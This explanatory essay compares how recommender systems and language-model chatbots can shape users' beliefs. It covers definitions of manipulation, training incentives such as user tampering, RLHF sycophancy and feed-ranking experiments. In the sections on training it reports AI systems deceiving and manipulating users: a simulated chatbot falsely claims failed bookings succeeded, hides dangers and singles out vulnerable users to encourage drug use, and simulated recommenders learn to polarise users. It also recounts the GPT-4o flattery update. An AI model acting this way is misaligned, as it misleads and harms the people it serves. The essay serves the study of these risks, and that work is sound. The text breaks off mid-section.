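# How recommender systems and general AI differ in their power to shape beliefs and emotions

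## Two kinds of AI system and what counts as manipulation

A recommender system is software that ranks existing items (posts, videos, songs, products) for each user, usually by predicting which of them the user will click, watch or react to. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok use recommender systems for their feeds. A recommender is the narrow system in this comparison because it only ranks items. General-purpose AI is a model that can do many kinds of task from instructions, and today it is nearly always a large language model. Such a model first learns from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to shape how it responds to people. A chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation.

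Both kinds of system can change what people believe and how they feel. Three questions about this power are easily confused, but each needs its own evidence: whether a system can change minds at all, whether it does so by manipulation, and whether it does so in ordinary use, when nobody has set it up to persuade.

### One user, two encounters

Suppose a city is considering a charge on cars entering the centre, and Dana, a resident, is undecided. When she scrolls her social media feed, the ranking software starts with a large pool of posts and uses her past behaviour to estimate how likely she is to click on each one, comment on it or watch it to the end. It combines these estimates into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Dana comes across a video of a shopkeeper who is furious about the trade he expects to lose, and she watches it to the end. The software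 records this and will use it in tomorrow's ranking.

The next morning she asks a chatbot whether the charge is a good idea, and the model writes a new reply to her question. After she mentions that she runs a bakery and drives in at five in the morning, it discusses early deliveries and exemptions. When she objects that exemptions never last, it addresses that objection.

The recommender can only show Dana what other people have posted. It cannot soften the shopkeeper's video or answer her doubts about it, but it chooses which posts she sees, in what order and how often. It could show her a one-sided set of posts all evening, even if each one were honest. The language model can write an argument that nobody has made before and tailor it to a baker.

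The two systems also learn about Dana in different ways. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) distinguishes revealed preferences, which a system infers from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people express directly. The feed relies mostly on revealed preferences, and its inferences can be wrong. Dana may have watched the video because she agreed with it, because it annoyed her, or because she knows the shop. In the conversation, she said directly what she does for a living and what worries her.

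Finally, the subject appeared in Dana's feed without her asking about it, while she was looking at holiday pictures. With the chatbot, she chose the topic and knew she was getting an answer to a question, so she was better able to weigh the answer, although she also paid it far more attention.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes three risks of conversation with a model: the model can adjust its approach to each reply in real time, it can move a person over a long exchange in steps too small to notice, and there are far too many conversations for humans to review. Feeds can also influence people gradually, since people scroll them for years. But feeds can adjust to a person's reactions only crudely, if at all. A ranking system can respond when a viewer stops watching, but it has no access to the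 objection that made her stop.

### Influence, persuasion, manipulation

Influence, the broadest term, covers any change in a person's beliefs, feelings or behaviour that a system causes, good or bad. Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or does. Some writers include threats in persuasion, while others limit it to reasoned argument. El-Sayed and colleagues use a definition between these two and divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on facts, reasons and evidence that the person can examine. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, typically without the person noticing how it works. In their fuller definition, manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. One such bias is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily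 than an equal gain.

Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. It does not require a false statement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a flight and tells you about real, recent plane crashes. Manipulation can also occur without deception, as when someone exploits another person's guilt without causing her to believe anything false.

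Coercion narrows a person's acceptable options to one, usually by a threat, and relies on her to reason correctly and take it. Carroll and colleagues add a borderline case in which a search engine hides results from a user who depends on it. The search engine would hold something like coercive power over her because it determines what she can choose from.

The distinctions are fairly easy to apply to Dana's conversation. Citing traffic figures from cities that already have a charge would be rational persuasion, telling her that her neighbours will think her selfish if she opposes the charge would be manipulation, and inventing a study would be deception. The distinctions are harder to apply to the feed, because a recommender makes no claims of its own. If the shopkeeper's video misleads Dana, the shopkeeper misled her, and the recommender's part was to show her the video at that moment. A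 claim of manipulation against a recommender therefore has to rest on its pattern of selection, for instance if it has learned which posts make Dana angry and keeps showing them to her.

For both kinds of system, an appeal to emotion does not by itself show manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs give most smokers no new information, yet few people would call them plainly manipulative. Real cases can also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session.

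### Four axes

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation between humans, let alone one that fits software. Carroll and colleagues therefore map the possible definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They focus mainly on manipulation that designers did not plan.

**Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score in training. Causal influence diagrams, which trace the paths from a system's actions to its reward, are the usual tool for finding such incentives. A recommender scored on engagement, measured by activity such as clicks and watch time, could score higher if Dana became easier to predict. A language model trained on human ratings has an incentive to win the rater's approval, and an authoritative tone may win it even when the answer is wrong. Language models can also learn to manipulate by imitating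 the many examples in novels and internet text. This axis is an imperfect guide to manipulation because a system may lack the data or capacity to act on an incentive, and a system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by accident.

**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. One test they report, by the legal and AI scholar Hal Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefits from it. The third condition is hard to check because what a system "foresees" is usually buried in its internal numbers, in language models as much as in many recommenders. Dropping the intent requirement also creates a problem. Recommenders sometimes try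 out items more or less at random to learn. If one such trial harmed Dana and raised engagement, but the software never repeated it, "manipulation" would seem the wrong word.

**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Dana probably knows that software ranks her feed, but not why it picked the shopkeeper. She can read the chatbot's whole reply, but she cannot see how developers trained the chatbot or any hidden instructions from the company that runs it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the same gaps in knowledge should count as covertness in every context. Awareness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them nudges them towards saying yes.

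They nonetheless think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not. Franklin and colleagues offer a good counterexample, the guilt trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips among everyday manipulative tactics, along with peer pressure and emotional blackmail, and the target often sees what is going on. Someone who recognises a guilt trip, resents it and gives in anyway still had more than one acceptable option, so she has not been coerced. The philosophical paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* likewise uses counterexamples to reject accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence or as the bypassing of reason. Covertness is better treated as a warning sign than as a requirement, which is why the definition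 of manipulation given earlier says "typically".

**Harm** may be the hardest axis to judge. On one account that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this test means comparing what happened with an alternative that did not. For the feed, the alternative might be posts in chronological order, a random selection, a competitor's feed, or an evening without any platform. For the chatbot, it might be a web search or a conversation with a friend. Dana's opinion would probably have shifted somewhat in any of these cases. Even once the alternative is chosen, someone has to decide whether the shift was bad for her, and because her opinion is about a road charge, people will answer according to their politics. Some researchers avoid this judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition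 also includes a program that orders maths exercises to improve a student's understanding.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm, and much of the confusion about harm comes from using one word for both. Process harm occurs when influence bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, which wrongs her regardless of the result. Outcome harm occurs when she ends up worse off because of the influence.

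Outcome harm and process harm can each occur without the other. Someone persuaded by good arguments to make a nutritious meal may serve it to a child who has an allergy nobody knew about, which causes outcome harm through a blameless process. If a chatbot frightened Dana into supporting a policy that later did her a great deal of good, she would have suffered only process harm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans manipulative AI techniques only if they also cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains this condition.

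Before a product is released, looking for process harm is more practical than looking for harmful outcomes, because outcomes depend heavily on the user. Advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. Process harm is easier to find in a chatbot than in a recommender system. A reader can identify a chatbot's tactics, such as an appeal to guilt, in the transcript. A recommender system's feed is a list of posts, which may all be unobjectionable individually.

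### How researchers measure influence

The basic experiment is the same for any system. Researchers ask people for their view on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour), randomly assign them to use the system or to a control group that doesn't, and then ask again. Random assignment is essential because people who choose to use a chatbot, or to spend hours on a feed, differ from those who don't. With enough participants, it makes the groups alike in everything except the treatment. Comparing the results with the control group also accounts for anything else that changes opinions during the experiment, such as a news story or being asked the same question twice.

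Say both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the chatbot group averages 58 and the control group 52. The effect is the difference, 6 points. To compare it with results from studies that used other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers in the group:

effect in SDs = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ SD

With an SD of 25 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 25, or 0.24 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group scores higher than about 59 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. SDs allow only a rough comparison between studies, because the same 6 points is more SDs in a group whose members mostly agree and whose answers therefore vary less. An average change of 6 points could also mean that everyone moved 6 points, or that one person in five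 moved 30 and the rest did not move.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person changed sides, studies often report an odds ratio instead. If 40 of 100 people switch in the treated group and 25 of 100 switch in the control group, the odds of switching are 40/60 (about 0.67) and 25/75 (about 0.33), so the odds ratio is 2. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

The meaning of the result depends on what the control group does while the other group talks to the chatbot. If the control group reads nothing, the effect includes everything the chatbot group learned about the subject. If it reads a one-sided text, the effect is only what the conversation adds to reading.

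Experiments of this kind are much easier to run on chatbots. A researcher can test a real language model on real participants in an afternoon. A large platform's ranking software belongs to the company, which has little reason to let outsiders test it for manipulation, and any effect may take months to build up. Outsiders often rely on fake accounts that record what the feed serves, or on simulated users, but Carroll and colleagues note that neither method measures changes in a real person's beliefs. If fewer effects have been measured for feeds than for chatbots, this may be partly because companies control the ranking software.

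A large effect on belief also does not show that a system manipulates. Suppose Dana moves 20 points towards supporting the charge after talking to the chatbot. She may have learned, correctly, that early deliveries would be exempt, or she may have given way to the remark about her neighbours. The scale records 20 points in both cases. For this reason, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call the change of belief and behaviour in their experiments at Google DeepMind "persuasive" efficacy and count manipulative tactics separately. Conversely, a guilt trip that leaves Dana's view unchanged scores zero on the scale, but it is still an attempt to get round her judgement. To tell persuasion from manipulation, researchers need evidence about whether the claims were true, what pressure the replies applied, and what the person knew about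 the system's purpose.

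## How training can reward a system for changing its users

A system can become good at influencing people without anyone planning it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. Whether changing the user raises the score depends on what the score measures, who supplies it and how much of the future it includes. Recommenders and language models differ on all three.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

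A large platform has too many posts to examine each one when Dana opens the app, so it ranks them in stages. Fast, rough methods first cut the pool to perhaps a thousand candidates. Some are from accounts she follows. Others come from a model that represents each user and post as a list of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match hers.

A slower, more accurate model then estimates the probability of each possible reaction from Dana, including hiding the post. The platform's staff have given each reaction a weight, and the weighted sum is the post's score. With invented weights, the formula might be:

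score = 1 × P(click) + 5 × P(comment) + 2 × P(watch to end) − 20 × P(hide)

Suppose the model gives the shopkeeper's video probabilities of 0.30, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.01. Its score is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.70. A calm explainer from the city council, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.01, 0.15 and 0.002, scores 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.66. Dana is more likely to click on the explainer, but the video ranks higher because the staff decided that a comment is worth five clicks.

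The platform logs what Dana does and regularly retrains the model on the logs, so each new model learns from reactions to posts that an older model picked. If a month of angry videos has given Dana more appetite for them, the retrained model will predict more clicks on angry videos. The logs record Dana's clicks but not whether the feed created the taste behind them or Dana already had it.

### The next click and the sum of clicks

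Suppose a user sees one news item a day. She clicks on calm news with probability 0.5 and on sensational news with probability 0.4, but one day of sensational news raises her later probability of clicking on it to 0.7. A system that maximises the next click picks calm news on the first day, because she is more likely to click on it, and will keep picking it unless it tries something else.

A system that maximises clicks over two days compares two-day plans. Two days of calm news yield 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected clicks, and two days of sensational news yield 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. If the user's interest in calm news stays the same, one day of each yields 0.9 in either order. The sensational plan now scores highest, but only because the first day of sensational news raises her click rate for it from 0.4 to 0.7. If that rate had stayed at 0.4, the plan would have yielded 0.8.

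Systems that maximise a sum over time usually rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding outcomes. Designers often multiply each later reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. In this example, the sensational plan is better when γ is above 0.5, because 0.4 + 0.7γ then exceeds 0.5 + 0.5γ. Over thirty days without discounting, the sensational plan earns 20.7 clicks and the calm plan earns 15.

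A short-sighted system can also come to choose sensational news by accident. If it shows sensational news once as a random trial, the user's click rate rises to 0.7, and the system chooses sensational news from the next day on. But only training on clicks summed over the longer period rewards giving up clicks today to change her.

A causal influence diagram makes the difference visible. It uses squares for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, and an arrow means that one thing affects another. For this user, two of the paths are:

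today's item → today's click → today's reward

today's item → tomorrow's taste → tomorrow's click → tomorrow's reward

The designers intended the first path. The second runs through the user's taste, and it gives the system an incentive to change that taste if the change brings more reward. If a system maximises only today's reward, the diagram has no diamond for tomorrow's reward, so the second path doesn't lead to any reward the system maximises.

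*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) draws this kind of diagram for media recommenders and uses an example of two students to explain why taste needs its own circle. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Taste therefore affects the next click in ways that past clicks don't capture.

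They call it user tampering when a system raises its long-term reward by changing users' opinions or tastes, and they distinguish whether tampering is possible from whether it happens. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can shift the user's taste and would get more reward by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend if recommendations could not change taste. In the two-day example, training would then settle on calm news, but it actually settles on sensational news, so the system exploits tampering.

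Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a recommender on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each session, it made thirty recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They built in a rule, loosely based on research into polarisation, that seeing articles from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave the centrist user centrist articles. The system followed the same three phases with users it had not been trained on.

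A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on the polarising policy even though a safer one was available. The result also suggests that a platform in this position could give up the polarising policy without losing many clicks.

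### When a short-sighted objective is not enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how a system can learn to change its users even when its objective is short-sighted and leaves out future reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future data, for instance by changing its users. The paper calls an incentive present if a behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the training method can pick up the behaviour, and pursued if the trained system behaves that way. A short-sighted objective leaves the incentive present and is meant to keep it from being revealed.

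Their test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns the agent half a point more now but lowers its reward at the next step by a full point. An agent trained only on its present reward should therefore defect every time, just as the short-sighted recommender shows calm news. With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected.

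Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the highest-scoring fifth. Each learner still trained only on its present reward. But learners that happened to cooperate scored higher because of their earlier cooperation, so the outer loop tended to copy them, and in large populations cooperation often became the norm. Q-learning, a standard method, went wrong in three of five runs even without an outer loop. It kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time because its estimates failed to separate the value of a move from the value of the situations in which it usually made that move.

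They also built a toy news recommender in which showing a type of article at the top always increased a user's interest in it, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users shifted faster. The researchers had built some drift into the environment, so the finding is the extra drift, which appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent. They tried rotating learners between separate copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from users it had changed. This largely fixed the problem in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in the news recommender.

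Population-based training differs from routine retraining on logs. It is more like a company running several short-sighted rankers for a few weeks and keeping the one with the most user activity. That comparison includes later clicks even if none of the rankers takes them into account, so it could select for the same effect. This is an inference from the toy results, as Krueger and colleagues did not test a company's release process.

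### Estimating and penalising the shift

Every feed affects its users' tastes to some degree, so a platform might try to forecast the effect before it releases a new ranking policy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model to do this, using records of what a feed offered and what each user chose. The model infers a user's current preferences from that history and uses them to predict her next choice. Running the model forward under a new policy forecasts how preferences would change.

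Deciding which movements are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining a bad shift and instead name two reference points that they regard as fairly safe: the preferences a user started with, and those she would have developed with a random feed. They then train the recommender on a combined score:

score = engagement by current preferences + a × engagement by initial preferences + b × engagement by random-feed preferences

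The weights a and b set how much the reference points count. Suppose we apply only the first two terms, with equal weight, to the two-day example. Calm news earns 1.0 by the user's current taste and 1.0 by her initial taste, a total of 2.0. Sensational news earns 1.1 by her current taste but only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by her initial taste, a total of 1.9, so calm news scores higher again.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-term system without a penalty earned 7.49 units of engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. Judged by users' initial preferences, the same choices scored −0.08 and 1.99 respectively. The long-term system had moved users into one small region of possible tastes, and the short-sighted system had pushed them in the same direction less strongly. Adding the penalty lowered the long-term system's engagement, which reflects users' current preferences, to 5.28 and raised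 its score by their initial preferences to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30 per cent, enough for a company that depends on engagement to notice.

The method has to make assumptions about how preferences lead to choices, and it can penalise changes that a user would welcome, such as an interest in politics she developed on her own. A random feed also only roughly approximates having no influence on the user.

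The evidence from these three papers comes from simulated users, whose tastes respond to the feed because the researchers programmed them to. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which shifting preferences would increase the reward of a system optimised for the long term. Much less is known about deployed recommenders. Carroll and colleagues write that these have traditionally been optimised for the short term, with a growing trend towards long-term engagement, and cite work at YouTube and Meta in which reinforcement learning brought real gains. Some real systems are therefore trained on rewards that include later behaviour. But as of 2022, according to the same paper, nobody had measured how much undesirable preference shift occurs in practice. Experiments that alter real people's feeds can measure a change in opinion, but they don't show whether the ranking software had learned to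 cause it.

### Imitation and ratings in language models

A language model can learn manipulative techniques by imitating the text it is first trained on. But this stage of training does not reward the model for its effect on anyone. The text already exists, so the model's predictions cannot change it or the people who wrote it, and the causal influence diagram for this stage has no path through a person.

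People enter the diagram in post-training. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The standard formula links scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers then train the language model to write replies with high scores. The reward depends on what the rater thinks of the reply, so a reply can earn a higher reward by being better or just seeming better. One easy way to seem better is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

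Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply 55 times in 100 when the user is wrong. By the formula, its score is about 0.2 higher than the other reply's. Training usually adds a penalty, with a weight β, for moving away from the starting model, and the best solution multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that agreed with mistaken users 20 per cent of the time would come to agree about 65 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training often stops short of the best solution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process, in which comparisons produce a biased reward and the reward makes the trained model agree more.

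Researchers disagree about how strongly raters prefer agreement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no quantity of comparisons can cure sycophancy, because a choice between two replies doesn't record whether the rater found one better or just more agreeable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined such comparisons and found a weaker preference for agreement than this argument suggests. They used an automated grader to score how far each reply endorsed the user's claims, and whether the claims deserved it. In a dataset from paid crowdworkers, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from an open website and 1.5 points in a dataset whose raters were recruited in five countries to capture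 diverse values.

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the open website favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the five-country raters leaned slightly against it. The results evidently depend a great deal on who does the rating and under what instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model trained mostly on users who are right may learn that agreement earns reward in general.

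Developers increasingly use another language model as the rater, so the problem now lies in the written grading instructions. The same team searched for well-meant values, such as empathy and social harmony, that would lead an automated rater to favour sycophancy. They then trained a small model under instructions that emphasised those values. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when trained under instructions that played those values down. This effect is modest, especially as the researchers had picked the values likely to produce it.

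### When users supply the reward

A paid rater usually judges replies to somebody else's message, and the model has no information about the rater, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. When a company trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from its own users, the reward comes from the same person the model is replying to, and the conversation contains many clues about that person. The model can then learn what works on a particular user.

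In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training could produce. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give feedback. In each round, they collected new conversations and trained the model on the replies that had received especially good or bad feedback. The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds.

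In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it talked the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. This is a conversational version of the two-day example, because the reward comes after the model has changed what the user does.

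In the best-known experiment, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot acting as a therapist, making most users reward sound advice and a few reward encouragement of their worst impulses. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged, for example, their drug use, while advising everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions never called them gullible. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because they contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

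Attempts to prevent the harm only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task it led the system to discourage users instead of lying about success, which was harder to spot.

The experiment involved no real people, so it shows that training can teach a system to find and exploit users who reward harmful replies, but not how many such users exist. Williams and colleagues also tried longer horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce much more harm than it did over one or two.

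The closest later evidence from real users comes from Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the underlying model, which Meta openly optimised for engagement. Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these only to help select training examples. The team found such signals noisy and considers using them directly in reinforcement learning an open problem.

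For each public release, Meta gave the new model to a random group of users and compared their activity over a week with that of users on the old one. Seven of eight releases increased activity. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in how much active users used them. The exception, version 12, had scored unusually well on the reward model but lowered the second measure by 2.9 per cent, a sign that training had exploited the reward model's errors.

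Meta's reinforcement learning scored only one reply at a time, while the week-long test decided whether a version was good enough. This resembles the short-sighted learners and outer loop that Krueger and colleagues describe. But Nie and colleagues report how active users were, not whether their beliefs changed or the system used manipulative tactics, so their results don't show whether people came back because the conversation was better or because the system had exploited their weaknesses.

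### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update completely within days, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

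OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* later gave a fuller account. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

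OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. Users in a trial liked the new model, which persuaded OpenAI to release it. The trial was a poor check on the extra reward because both relied on users' immediate approval. The episode makes the mechanism in Williams and colleagues' simulations more credible, though OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not say that the thumbs ratings were the sole cause.

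OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation, but personalisation carries its own risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. Each test covered a single reply to a prepared message, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people meet sycophancy in daily use, but they do show that the problem persisted after the GPT-4o update.

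### How the incentives differ, and what they leave open

A recommender's typical incentive is to make a lasting change in a user's tastes so that she is easier to serve later, and the reward comes only after the change. But a language model trained on ratings can be rewarded as soon as an answer impresses the rater, whether or not she still believes it the next day.

For this reason, a remedy that helps with recommenders can make chatbots worse. Shortening the horizon weakens a recommender's incentive to reshape Dana's tastes, but it trains a chatbot to favour whatever pleases her now, which is the error OpenAI described. Counting long-term satisfaction should help if Dana later regrets bad advice and marks it down. It could also give the chatbot the recommender's incentive to change her, because she may report being very satisfied once she has grown dependent on it.

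Neither incentive proves that a system manipulates its users, because the system may never act on it. To test whether a real recommender exploits its influence, in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, someone would have to compare its choices with those of a system trained on users whose tastes never respond to the feed. Outsiders can't run that comparison, and even the platform would have to simulate those users.

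A positive result would not show that the system had manipulated its users, because that also depends on how it changed them. If the two-day example used string quartets instead of sensational news, the arithmetic would be the same. The listener would click less at first, acquire a taste for them, and click more afterwards. A music service trained on the two-day sum would be exploiting its influence over her, but few people would say it had manipulated her.

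## What feed ranking does to beliefs and emotions

Experiments since 2012 have found that ranking software clearly changes what people see and, at least briefly, how they feel. The evidence is more mixed on whether it changes how they regard their political opponents or what they believe about policy.

### Facebook and Instagram, 2012 to 2020

For a week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 randomly selected users to test whether emotions spread between people who are not physically together. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported it in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. According to Scientific American's *Facebook Emotions Are Contagious*, software labelled posts positive or negative by counting emotional words, so the researchers did not have to read them. Facebook then withheld some of the positive posts from one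 group's feeds and some of the negative posts from another's. Each group had its own control group, because positive words appeared in 47 per cent of posts and negative words in 22 per cent.

*Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. Pew Research Center quotes a statement in which Kramer put the effect at one fewer emotional word per thousand over the following week, which is so small that only a very large sample could reveal it. The experiment also measured feelings only indirectly, through what people wrote. Someone whose friends seem gloomy, for example, may keep her good news to herself out of tact.

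Participants did not know about the experiment. Facebook said its general data policy counted as consent. After a public outcry, Kramer apologised for how the paper described the research.

Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, reached a similar conclusion without altering anyone's feed. Using data from millions of Facebook users, they found that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. Friends often have similar moods because they lead similar lives, but that can't explain why one person's posts would follow the weather in a friend's city.

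Academics ran a larger set of experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. In one, Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the political content of the feeds changed substantially and people used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not detectably change. Related experiments that reduced the number of reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes. These results became the main evidence for the view that feeds hardly matter.

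### What people see

Much of the later work concerns Twitter, which became X in July 2023. Its users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and researchers could collect both through a browser extension without the company's help. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two feeds for 806 US users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then had the user rate them all in random order. The chronological tweets reflect the user's own choice of accounts, so the difference between the two sets comes from the ranking.

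The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 SD more anger and 0.24 SD more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. These SDs describe the spread of ratings among tweets, so they are not comparable with the SDs of people's opinions in other experiments.

Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (0.06 SD), but rated the ranked political tweets lower (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. For political tweets, then, the ranking gave people what they reacted to rather than what they said they wanted. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) study the same gap in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value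 tensions*. They labelled the basic human values that posts expressed in the feeds of 715 US users and compared them with what the ranking amplified. They attribute the mismatch with users' own values to tensions in what people engage with.

Gauthier and colleagues studied X in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk bought it. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Several hundred also installed an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. The average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations made up 11 per cent of the ranked feed and 27 per cent of the chronological feed. Political activists and entertainment accounts took up more of the ranked feed than of the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent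 of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed, and liberal posts made up 33 and 32 per cent.

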